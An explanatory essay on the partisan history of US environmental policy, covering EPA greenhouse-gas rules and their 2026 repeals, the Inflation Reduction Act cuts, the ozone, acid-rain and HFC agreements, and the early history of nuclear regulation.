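The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare." In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had given no good reason for refusing to decide whether greenhouse gases met this test. In December 2009 the EPA under Barack Obama concluded that six of them did. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and similar findings supported rules for power plants and oil and gas sites, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

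Obama's main rule for power plants, the Clean Power Plan of 2015, gave each state an emissions target. The EPA assumed states would meet it partly by generation shifting, which means running coal plants less and gas, wind and solar plants more. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016. The first Trump administration repealed it in 2019 and issued a weaker rule, which a federal appeals court struck down on the last full day of Trump's term. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, that Congress had never given the agency power to order generation shifting.

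Joe Biden's EPA tried again in 2024, this time with standards based on capturing carbon at coal plants and new gas plants. The second Trump administration proposed repealing them in June 2025 and repealed most of them on September 14, 2026. By then, three administrations had written rules for existing power plants, but no plant had been forced to cut its carbon dioxide emissions under any of them.

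The EPA's case for repealing the 2024 rule is that carbon capture is not available at the scale and speed the rule required, and that repeal will save up to $310 billion. But its fact sheet (EPA, 2026) also calls the rule "another notch in the Democrats' war on America's natural resources." Regulators rarely name the opposing party in official explanations of their rules.

The second Trump administration has also challenged the EPA's authority to issue the rules. The first had left the endangerment finding in place, but on February 12, 2026 the EPA rescinded it, along with every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, according to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency now argues that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, and that American vehicles emit too little to matter to the global climate. In September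 it proposed applying similar reasoning to the remaining power plant standards. It expects to finish that rule in 2027, and environmental groups will probably sue, according to ABC7 New York's *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026).

If the courts accept the EPA's reading, no later president could regulate greenhouse gases under the act, and a Democratic administration would need a new law from Congress. Massachusetts and about two dozen other states and territories have sued, as have environmental and health groups. On October 5, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the repeal during the case or to put the case on hold, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The parties had not yet settled a format for their written arguments, so a ruling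 before 2027 is unlikely. A win for the EPA could also hurt industry. The Harvard program points out that states might write their own rules and companies could face more lawsuits over climate damage once federal regulation no longer stands in the way.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and the cuts of 2025

In August 2022 Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* calls the largest climate bill in the country's history. It created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and efficiency but contained very little risk regulation, apart from a fee on methane leaks that Congress has since postponed to 2034. The Senate passed it 51–50 with the vice president's vote, and no Republican in either house supported it.

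Democrats could pass the law through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate approve taxes and spending by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of its 100 votes. The procedure excludes most regulation, which partly explains why the law paid companies to cut emissions instead of ordering them to. The next party to control Congress and the presidency could also use reconciliation to repeal the tax credits by a simple majority.

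The law's designers hoped that money would prevent this. According to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs were due to go to Republican-held districts. In December 2024, Biden predicted that senators from Republican states would protect the factories being built there. There were early signs that he might be right. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans publicly opposed full repeal of the credits, as Utility Dive reported, and 13 later asked the Senate to soften the House's cuts, according to E&E News' *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*.

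In July 2025 Congress made the cuts anyway, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. The Senate again voted 51–50 and the House 218–214, with every Democrat opposed. Of the 13 House Republicans who had written to the Senate, only Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania voted against the final bill. Republicans held 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the credit for clean energy manufacturing, and all 17 members voted for the bill (Olorunnipa, *Biden’s climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*).

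The cuts were uneven, however, as Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) shows:

| Tax credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| New wind and solar plants | Limited it to projects that start construction before July 5, 2026 or produce power before 2028 |
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles bought after September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency | Ended it after 2025 |
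| Making clean energy parts | Cut its projected cost by about half |
| New nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission plants | Kept it in full for projects that start construction before 2033 |
| Carbon capture | Kept it, and raised it by about 40 percent for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 |

The credits that survived best had support from industries that Republicans already backed, such as oil companies for carbon capture and corn and soybean farmers for fuels. Benefits to both parties' districts cannot alone explain this pattern, because wind and solar also had plenty of Republican beneficiaries. A Republican could defend carbon capture as help for the oil industry, but defending the wind credit meant siding with Biden against Trump, who had spent the campaign mocking wind turbines and electric cars.

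Local interests still had some influence. Three Republican senators won a slower end to the renewable credits, including two from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy bills could be big but not beautiful in GOP-led areas*. The CSIS analysis also found an effect in a 2023 House vote on solar tariffs, when 12 Democrats and eight Republicans broke with their parties. Each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the odds of the member voting for the tariffs, which protected those factories from imports. But this was a single bill that split the solar industry, and neither side was clearly pro-fossil-fuel. In 2025, by contrast, a Republican who wanted to save a local factory had to vote against the president's whole agenda.

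Many voters also did not connect the projects with the law. In three surveys of more than 5,000 people in total in 2024, Alexander Gazmararian, Nathan Jensen and Dustin Tingley found that people living near a clean energy project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit Biden. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports that 49 percent of respondents overall gave their governor at least some credit and 41 percent gave Biden some. Half of Republicans thought that such projects helped their local economy, but only 31 percent gave Biden any credit. Biden rarely promoted the law by name after the first months, perhaps to avoid harming projects in Republican areas. This may have protected individual projects, but it left the law with few defenders.

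A party-line law can survive, though. Obama's health care law also passed without Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, when millions of people stood to lose their insurance. By 2025, construction had not started on many of the factories that the 2022 law was meant to fund, and the climate credits might have had more defenders after another four years.

### What it takes to undo a commitment

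| Commitment | How the Trump administration or Congress undid it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, joined on the president's authority | Notice from the president | Notice in January 2025, exit in January 2026 |
| 1992 climate convention, approved by the Senate | Notice from the president | Notice in February 2026, exit due in February 2027 |
| Endangerment finding and vehicle standards | New rulemaking | Proposed in August 2025, final in February 2026, now in court |
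| 2024 power plant standards | New rulemaking | Proposed in June 2025, mostly repealed in September 2026 |
| Clean energy tax credits | Votes in the House and Senate | Passed in July 2025, with deadlines from September 2025 onward |

International agreements are the easiest climate commitments to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after that year's election, because the agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's wait. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office, and Trump began a second exit when he returned to office in January 2025.

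Trump then gave notice that the United States would also leave the 1992 convention. The United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2026) gives February 27, 2027 as the date of exit. The need for Senate approval had made the convention harder to join but did not make it harder to leave. That need could also make rejoining harder, since lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote or would need a new one. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a Democratic president could no longer rejoin it as quickly as Biden did.

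Undoing a regulation takes longer because the agency must publish a proposal, invite and answer comments, and then defend its reasons in court. Trying to skip these steps can fail. When Republican states and business groups challenged a Biden-era limit on soot, the Trump administration asked the judges to throw out the rule, but they upheld it, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports.

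The wind and solar credits in the 2022 law lasted less than three years before Congress cut them, while the endangerment finding lasted 16. A statute should be the hardest kind of policy to undo, because repeal needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature. But repeal also depends on who holds power, and in 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both houses. Some effects of the 2022 law will outlast it. Wind and solar projects that began construction before 2025 can still claim the older credits, and repeal will not remove plants that are already running.

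### Paris and the word "shall"

Republican opposition in the Senate also shaped the Paris Agreement. Many European governments wanted legally binding emissions targets, but the Obama administration would not accept any agreement that had to go to the Senate as a treaty, as the Council on Foreign Relations explained before the talks ended. In October 2015 the State Department told Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking binding targets, according to *The last minute correction to Paris* (2015).

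On December 12, the last day of the Paris climate talks, negotiators found that Article 4.4 of the final text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions targets, where earlier drafts had said "should." Of the two words, only "shall" creates a legal duty in a treaty. E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* recounts that Secretary of State John Kerry said the United States could not support the agreement unless the word changed. The chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, later told reporters there had been 90 minutes of argument, according to The Hill's *Negotiator*. The French hosts then announced that "shall" had been a typing error, and the conference adopted the agreement with "should." Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement* reports that the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of Congo said nobody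 believed the explanation.

Almost 200 governments had accepted weaker wording because of a Senate none of them could negotiate with. It is less clear how much they lost. Lawfare's *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* argues that the Americans were too cautious, since presidents make more than 90 percent of the country's binding international agreements without the Senate's consent. China and India had also resisted binding targets for themselves, so the Senate was not the only obstacle to a stronger text. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, by the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky (2016), says nobody can tell definitively how much it matters whether commitments are binding. Canada was far from meeting its binding target under the Kyoto Protocol when it withdrew in 2011.

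Other governments could rely on the United States to take part in the process while a Democrat was president, but not to meet its target or pay what it had promised. The target depended on rules that the next president could repeal. Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and paid $1 billion before Trump stopped the payments. Biden resumed them. In January 2026 the Trump administration said it would leave the fund at once, according to The New Arab's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening pullback*. Two months earlier, the administration had sent no delegation to the UN climate talks in Brazil.

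Even so, other governments did not give up. When Trump announced that the US would leave the 1992 convention, the European Union condemned the decision and said it would keep working with other countries. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, no other country had ever announced that it was leaving.

### Republicans turn against wind and solar

For years, polls suggested, much as Campbell and Kay's experiments had, that green technology could appeal to people who disliked climate regulation. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), a survey of 3,524 adults that March, shows how much of this appeal has gone. (Both parties' figures include independents who lean toward them.)

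| View | Republicans, earlier | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 | Partisan gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country should put renewable energy ahead of fossil fuels | 65% (2020) | 28% | 83% | 55 points |
| The government should encourage wind and solar power | 54% (2022) | 44% | 85% | 41 points |
| The government should encourage nuclear power | 42% (2022) | 54% | 38% | 16 points |

Republicans have also changed their minds about the technologies themselves. Since 2021, the share who think solar power is better for the environment than most other sources has fallen by 14 points, and the share who think the same of wind has fallen by 12. Solar and wind power did not become worse for the environment in those five years, so the likelier reason is that Democrats made them the center of their climate policy and Trump attacked them. This looks like the reverse of solution aversion,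 because an existing dispute over climate change spread to the proposed solutions.

Some of the decline may have other causes. Pew ran the survey a few weeks into a war with Iran that had pushed up gasoline prices, and people worried about fuel supply may want more drilling. Local fights over wind and solar farms have also multiplied. But the decline began well before the war and continued under Trump, which does not fit Erik Johnson's finding that Republican voters' support for environmental spending recovers when their party holds the White House. Support for nuclear power, which also produces no carbon dioxide when it runs, rose in both parties. Republicans therefore seem to reject only the low-carbon technologies they associate with Democrats.

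### Did partisanship hurt climate policy?

Heninger thinks partisanship has hindered American climate regulation. In 1990, more than 70 percent of people in each party supported more environmental spending, but overall support then fell as Republican support declined. Gallup's measures of overall concern about global warming were roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. Heninger also counted major environmental laws and amendments by presidential term, and found far more in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than since. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but never approved another four that presidents signed between 1989 and 2001.

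These counts show what changed, but not that partisanship caused all of it. Support above 70 percent had little room to rise, and the flat trend in Gallup's polls doesn't show how opinion would have changed without the party fight. Lawmaking was also likely to slow somewhat once Congress had passed the basic statutes on air, water and waste. Heninger built the count mostly from laws that the EPA administers and their amendments, so it can easily miss a tax law such as the Inflation Reduction Act.

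That law is the best evidence for the opposite view, that a cause can benefit when one party is fully committed to it. Democrats passed it with no votes to spare in the Senate, which they could hardly have done if climate had been a minor concern for them. Waiting for Republican support would probably have produced nothing, given how few Republicans had voted for the McCain-Lieberman bill. Congress cut back the law after three years, but companies had already built some of the factories and power plants, and several credits survived.

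People who take this view also argue that American unity mattered less than prices and other countries' choices. German subsidies created much of the early demand for solar panels, Chinese factories then made them in enormous numbers, and their price fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s. In the United States, the Clean Power Plan was meant to cut power plants' emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. The plan never took effect, but American plants reached that level by 2019, mainly because cheap gas, wind and solar power displaced coal.

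Both sides can be partly right, because they compare different things. Heninger compares the partisan decades with the cooperation before them. Defenders of the 2022 law compare it with what Congress could have passed that year, when cooperation was no longer available. The defenders' comparison is a good reason to have voted for the law in 2022, but it doesn't show that losing Republican support in the 1990s was harmless.

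The argument from falling prices also applies only where the cleaner option becomes the cheaper one. A company will build a solar farm to make money, whichever party is in power. Capturing carbon at a coal plant adds equipment and uses some of the plant's power, so few owners will do it without a rule or a subsidy. The subsidy survived in 2025 because Republicans wanted it too, but the 2024 rule requiring capture had only Democratic support and lasted little more than two years.

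## The ozone layer and acid rain: environmental rules passed by both parties

In March 1988, three months before James Hansen's testimony on global warming, the Senate approved a treaty to protect the ozone layer with no votes against it. In 1990 large majorities of both parties voted to halve the power plant pollution that causes acid rain. Environmental groups campaigned hard for both measures and industry at first resisted them, much as with climate, but neither measure became associated with only one party.

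### Ozone: from spray cans to DuPont's change of position

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Companies used these cheap, nontoxic gases in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

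DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity, promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but meanwhile lobbied to delay regulation. Consumers did not wait for that research, and Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in 1975. Oregon banned them, and federal agencies then phased out most of the rest. Most European governments did not follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because the United States acted alone.

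In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped found a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. The proposal soon stalled. The Reagan administration was not interested in new rules, and scientists had cut their estimate of future ozone loss from 10 to 15 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Researchers disagreed about the cause, but the hole alarmed the public far more than a slow decline in ozone had. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, warned that delay could bring an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump."

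In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It still saw no immediate danger, but said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if governments gave companies a reason to make them. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a large part of the motive. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would not pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules eventually, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too.

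DuPont's executives always said they had followed the science. The company's own scientists had concluded that summer that growing production would deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. But DuPont's scientific and commercial reasons for changing its position emerged at the same time, so it is hard to tell how far the company would have moved for either reason alone.

### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

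The main political opposition to a strong treaty came from Reagan's own cabinet. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, shows Interior Secretary Donald Hodel leading a group that questioned the science and opposed deep cuts. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, warned in a memo that the administration might find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party." According to Time's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan*, environmentalists and other officials ridiculed Hodel's suggestion that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

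Secretary of State George Shultz and EPA head Lee Thomas wanted a freeze on CFCs, followed by a cut of 20 percent and then another 30 percent. The State Department argued that if the talks failed, courts would probably force the EPA to impose limits on American companies alone.

In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been skeptical of regulation, compared the costs and benefits. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, gave these estimates for the United States:

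| Step | Skin cancer deaths avoided, among people alive or born by 2075 | Value in 1987 dollars | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 percent cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | At most $13 billion |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | No separate figure |

The freeze and first cut would therefore yield roughly $100 in benefits for each dollar of cost. The ratio for the second cut was much smaller, but the council still thought that cut was justified. The estimates assumed that people would not change their behavior, so Hodel's argument for hats and sunglasses was a fair objection in principle. But these would have had to prevent about 99 percent of the deaths before the costs of the freeze and first cut exceeded the benefits.

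Reagan met his advisers on June 18 and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By June 24 he had initialed every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody has found a record of why he chose them. The National Security Archive credits Shultz's lobbying and the economists' figures, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration. The White House chose not to publicize the decision.

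Twenty-four governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, agreeing to the freeze and both cuts. The Senate approved it 83–0 on March 14, 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). Ten days earlier, DuPont's chairman had written to senators that the evidence did not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions," according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper. Later in March, a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

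### Acid rain and tradable permits

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and falls in rain. By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that acid rain was killing forests and the fish in their lakes. Earlier pollution rules had mostly limited each plant's emissions or required specific equipment. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which George H. W. Bush signed, instead set up a cap-and-trade system in which power plants could trade allowances, each a permit to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide.

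The government gave plants the allowances for free, monitored emissions continuously and fined owners $2,000 for each ton they emitted without an allowance. Trading began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 the limit applied to about 3,200 units and was half the 1980 level of emissions.

In a hypothetical example of how trading saves money, two plants each emit 10,000 tons of pollution a year, and the government wants to cut their total by 8,000 tons. Plant A can switch to low-sulfur coal for $200 per ton of pollution avoided, but Plant B needs new equipment that costs $600 per ton.

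| Method | Cost to Plant A | Cost to Plant B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant must cut 4,000 tons | $0.8 million | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |
| Each plant gets 6,000 allowances and may trade | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |

With trading, Plant A cuts all 8,000 tons for $1.6 million. It now emits only 2,000 tons, so it can sell 4,000 allowances to Plant B. At $300 each, the sale brings in $1.2 million and reduces Plant A's net cost to $0.4 million. Plant B cuts nothing and pays half as much for the allowances as it would have paid for the equipment. Total emissions are 12,000 tons under either method. The saving comes entirely from the difference in the plants' costs, so trading would save nothing if both could cut for $400 a ton.

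Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the actual cost savings from trading were between 15 and 90 percent, depending on which conventional rule is used for comparison. Emissions fell 36 percent from 1990 to 2004, while coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. About a third of the early reductions came from railroad deregulation rather than trading, because deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheaper in the East.

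The design appealed to Republicans partly because Republican administrations had developed it. Reagan's EPA had used trading to phase lead out of gasoline, saving about $250 million a year. Many liberals and environmentalists objected to selling a right to pollute. Congress could also give valuable allowances for free to plants in members' states, and extra incentives for pollution-control equipment protected miners of high-sulfur coal. In each house, 87 percent of Republicans supported the amendments in the first vote.

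Those votes were on a large bill that also covered other pollutants, so they do not measure support for trading alone. Members also tended to divide by region on energy and the environment at the time, with coal states on one side whichever party represented them. In 2009, when Democrats proposed permit trading for carbon dioxide, only 4 percent of House Republicans voted for it. Barack Obama's budget that year had called for auctioning every permit, which probably made it easier for opponents to call the plan a tax.

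The sulfur market eventually collapsed, though neither party repealed it. The 1990 law did not let the EPA tighten the limit when doctors learned how harmful the fine particles from sulfur dioxide were. George W. Bush's EPA tried to do so through a separate rule, but North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. In 2008 a federal court ruled that the Clean Air Act did not allow unlimited trading between states. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day, and by 2012 it was under a dollar. But emissions kept falling, and by 2010 they were far below the limit.

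### Refrigerants: the AIM Act and the Kigali Amendment

Many of the gases that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. Donald Trump did not send the amendment to the Senate, and by 2019 Republican senators were complaining about the delay, according to Roll Call's *Trump drags feet on climate treaty, and Republicans aren’t happy* (2019).

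Congress first passed a domestic law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which requires an 85 percent cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036. Trump signed it. The act passed as part of a much larger spending package, so the final vote is weak evidence of support for it. Its Senate co-sponsors are better evidence. Brookings' *Ratifying Kigali* reports that there were 17 Democrats and 17 Republicans.

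In September 2022, the month after the party-line votes on the Inflation Reduction Act, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment 69–27, five votes more than it needed. Republicans split 21 in favor and 27 against (Congressional Record, 2022).

| Vote | Result | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Senate, 1988 | 83–0 | All who voted | All who voted |
| Clean Air Act Amendments, Senate, 1990 | 89–11 | 87% | 91% |
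| Clean Air Act Amendments, House, 1990 | 401–21 | 87% | 96% |
| Spending package with AIM Act, Senate, 2020 | 92–6 | 44 | 46 |
| Spending package with AIM Act, House, 2020 | 359–53 | 128 | 230 |
| Kigali Amendment, Senate, 2022 | 69–27 | 21 of 48 | All who voted |

Business lobbying did much to win the votes of the 21 Republicans. Chemnick (2022), in *Why Republicans support Kigali*, describes companies lobbying their home-state senators for years, with help from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. American companies held patents on the replacements for HFCs and would have faced export barriers from 2033 if the United States stayed out of the agreement. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who led on the AIM Act, could point to three towns in his state where plants stood to gain jobs. Oil and coal companies also had little to lose, because HFCs are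 not fossil fuels.

Supporters also addressed two other Republican worries. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia told colleagues that the treaty gave the EPA no new powers, because the AIM Act already covered what it required. The Senate also voted 96–0 to add a declaration that China is not a developing country, though the two Republicans who proposed it, Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, still voted against the treaty. Environmental groups stayed in the background before the vote on the treaty, and several refused to comment to Chemnick. Minutes after that vote, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called Kigali and the Inflation Reduction Act "the strongest one-two punch against climate change" by any Congress.

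### The refrigerant rules since 2025

The AIM Act reduces the supply of HFCs and lets the EPA restrict their use in particular kinds of equipment. Joe Biden's EPA used that power in 2023 to set deadlines for new refrigeration systems. In October 2025 the Trump administration proposed relaxing the deadlines, and in May 2026 it gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years. The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) calls the old deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic" and attributes them to the "Biden-Harris Administration." The agency expects the change to save $976 million by 2050.

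Many American manufacturers objected because they had already invested in meeting the original dates. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that run on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that manufacturers feared Chinese companies would now sell older models in the American market, and that the EPA had not estimated the cost to companies that developed alternatives. Distributors and contractors had a different complaint. PHCC (2026), which represents plumbing and cooling contractors, and two other trade groups said in a joint statement that the rule would increase demand for HFCs while the law was cutting the supply.

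Five industry groups sued in June, according to NRDC, which filed its own suit the next month. One was the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which DuPont helped found under another name in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs. *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (SEJ, 2026) reports that eighteen states, all led by Democrats, sued in July along with Washington, D.C., and New York City. But one company that sued, Alta Refrigeration, thinks the EPA should have relaxed the rules further, according to McKenna's *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (2026).

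The supply cuts that Congress wrote into the AIM Act remain in force. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the way the EPA carries them out (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). Bipartisan support has so far protected the statute better than the rules one administration wrote under it. The president who signed the law relaxed those rules, even though much of the industry that had won Republican votes for the law objected.

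### What climate policy lacked

People usually give six reasons why Republicans accepted these limits but not limits on carbon dioxide.

| Explanation | CFCs, 1987–88 | Acid rain, 1990 | HFCs, 2020–22 | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes, for the chemicals | No |
| Available substitutes | Within about five years | Yes | Yes | Few at a similar price before the 2010s |
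| Advantage for American industry | Yes | For some companies | Yes | For some companies |
| Visible harm | Yes, from 1985 | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Low salience | No | No | Yes | No |
| Republican president | Yes | Yes | In 2020, not in 2022 | At times |

The availability of substitutes best fits these outcomes, since all three successes had them and climate policy mostly did not when the parties divided over it in the 1990s. CFCs made up so little of a refrigerator's price that a substitute costing several times as much made little difference to buyers. Power companies could cut sulfur emissions and keep burning coal. Replacing fossil fuels, however, meant changing most of the energy system.

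But substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, because Republican voters turned against wind and solar power after both had become cheap. Who sells the substitute probably matters too. DuPont could replace CFCs with something more profitable to sell the same customers, whereas coal companies don't sell solar panels. In 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe called alliances like the one over CFCs coalitions of "the green and the greedy" and expected them to be much harder to build for climate policy. The tax credit for carbon capture, which oil companies wanted, survived the Republican cuts of 2025.

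A deal is easier to negotiate when there are few producers, but the acid rain program covered thousands of generating units. Visible harm also explains less than it seems to. Nobody in the United States could see a hole over Antarctica, and scientists were still arguing about its cause during most of the negotiations. The drought and fires of 1988 gave climate campaigners a comparable opportunity. The ozone hole explains why governments acted in 1987 and not in 1982 better than it explains why both parties agreed.

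The ozone treaty was front-page news, so it clearly did not benefit from low public attention. The Kigali Amendment may have, because by 2022 a prominent climate campaign led by Democrats would have given Republicans a reason to vote no. Brookings notes that on the day the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the amendment, the cameras were at a House hearing on gasoline prices.

Republican presidents mattered to both the 1987 ozone agreement and the 1990 acid rain law. Reagan overruled his cabinet on the first, and George H. W. Bush proposed an emissions trading plan for the second. Yet the Kigali Amendment on ozone stalled under Trump and passed under Biden. Bush was also sympathetic to climate policy during his presidency, from 1989 to 1993, but he never asked Congress to limit carbon dioxide.

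The two earlier successes also came when Republicans and Democrats often voted together on the environment, so even a measure with fewer advantages might have passed. The Kigali Amendment is the only one of the three to face a separate vote after the parties had divided over climate. Patented substitutes existed, the amendment drew little publicity, and the Chamber of Commerce supported it, but most Republican senators who voted still opposed it.

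## Nuclear power in the United States, 1954 to 2010: from shared project to party issue

In the 1950s both American parties wanted nuclear power and argued mainly about who should build the reactors. In 1974 Congress voted almost unanimously to create the agency that regulates them. Only six years later, the Republican platform called for more reactors sooner, while the Democratic platform promised to retire them as alternative fuels became available.

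### One agency to promote and regulate

After the Second World War, Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly under the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies, although few people thought the country would need the electricity soon. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute the urgency mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would be the first to offer other countries peaceful atomic power. The act made the AEC responsible for making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from the dangers of those reactors.

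Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC. Democrats, who would later turn against nuclear power, held the committee's majority and were at this stage more impatient for it than Republicans. They thought that Dwight Eisenhower's administration was moving too slowly and relied too much on private companies. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, father of the later vice president, proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. Congress narrowly rejected the bill.

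That same year, the AEC's jobs came into conflict. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then approved a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. (The reactor's fuel partly melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.)

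The Joint Committee's staff considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it because there were too few qualified people. Instead, the committee's Democratic chairman, Clinton Anderson, added new safety procedures to a bill the industry badly wanted, which became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act provided $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor and in return required public hearings and publication of the advisers' reports.

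The AEC's regulators could not keep up with the rapid growth in reactor orders. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by half while its caseload grew about sevenfold, so each employee had more than four times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive compared the permit process to the Spanish Inquisition.

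The new reactors were also much larger than any in operation. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if the core of a large reactor lost its cooling water and melted, it might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the radioactive fuel and the public. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system preventing a meltdown. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak. The test equipment was too different from a real reactor to show that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep quiet about the results, even with the Joint Committee, because it feared they would delay licenses and weaken support for its breeder program.

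### The 1974 reorganization

By the early 1970s, both environmentalists and utilities were unhappy with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Environmentalists believed that it played down risks to protect the industry. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law in licensing a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. Utilities wanted faster decisions, and the AEC's poor reputation was encouraging lawsuits that delayed them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it.

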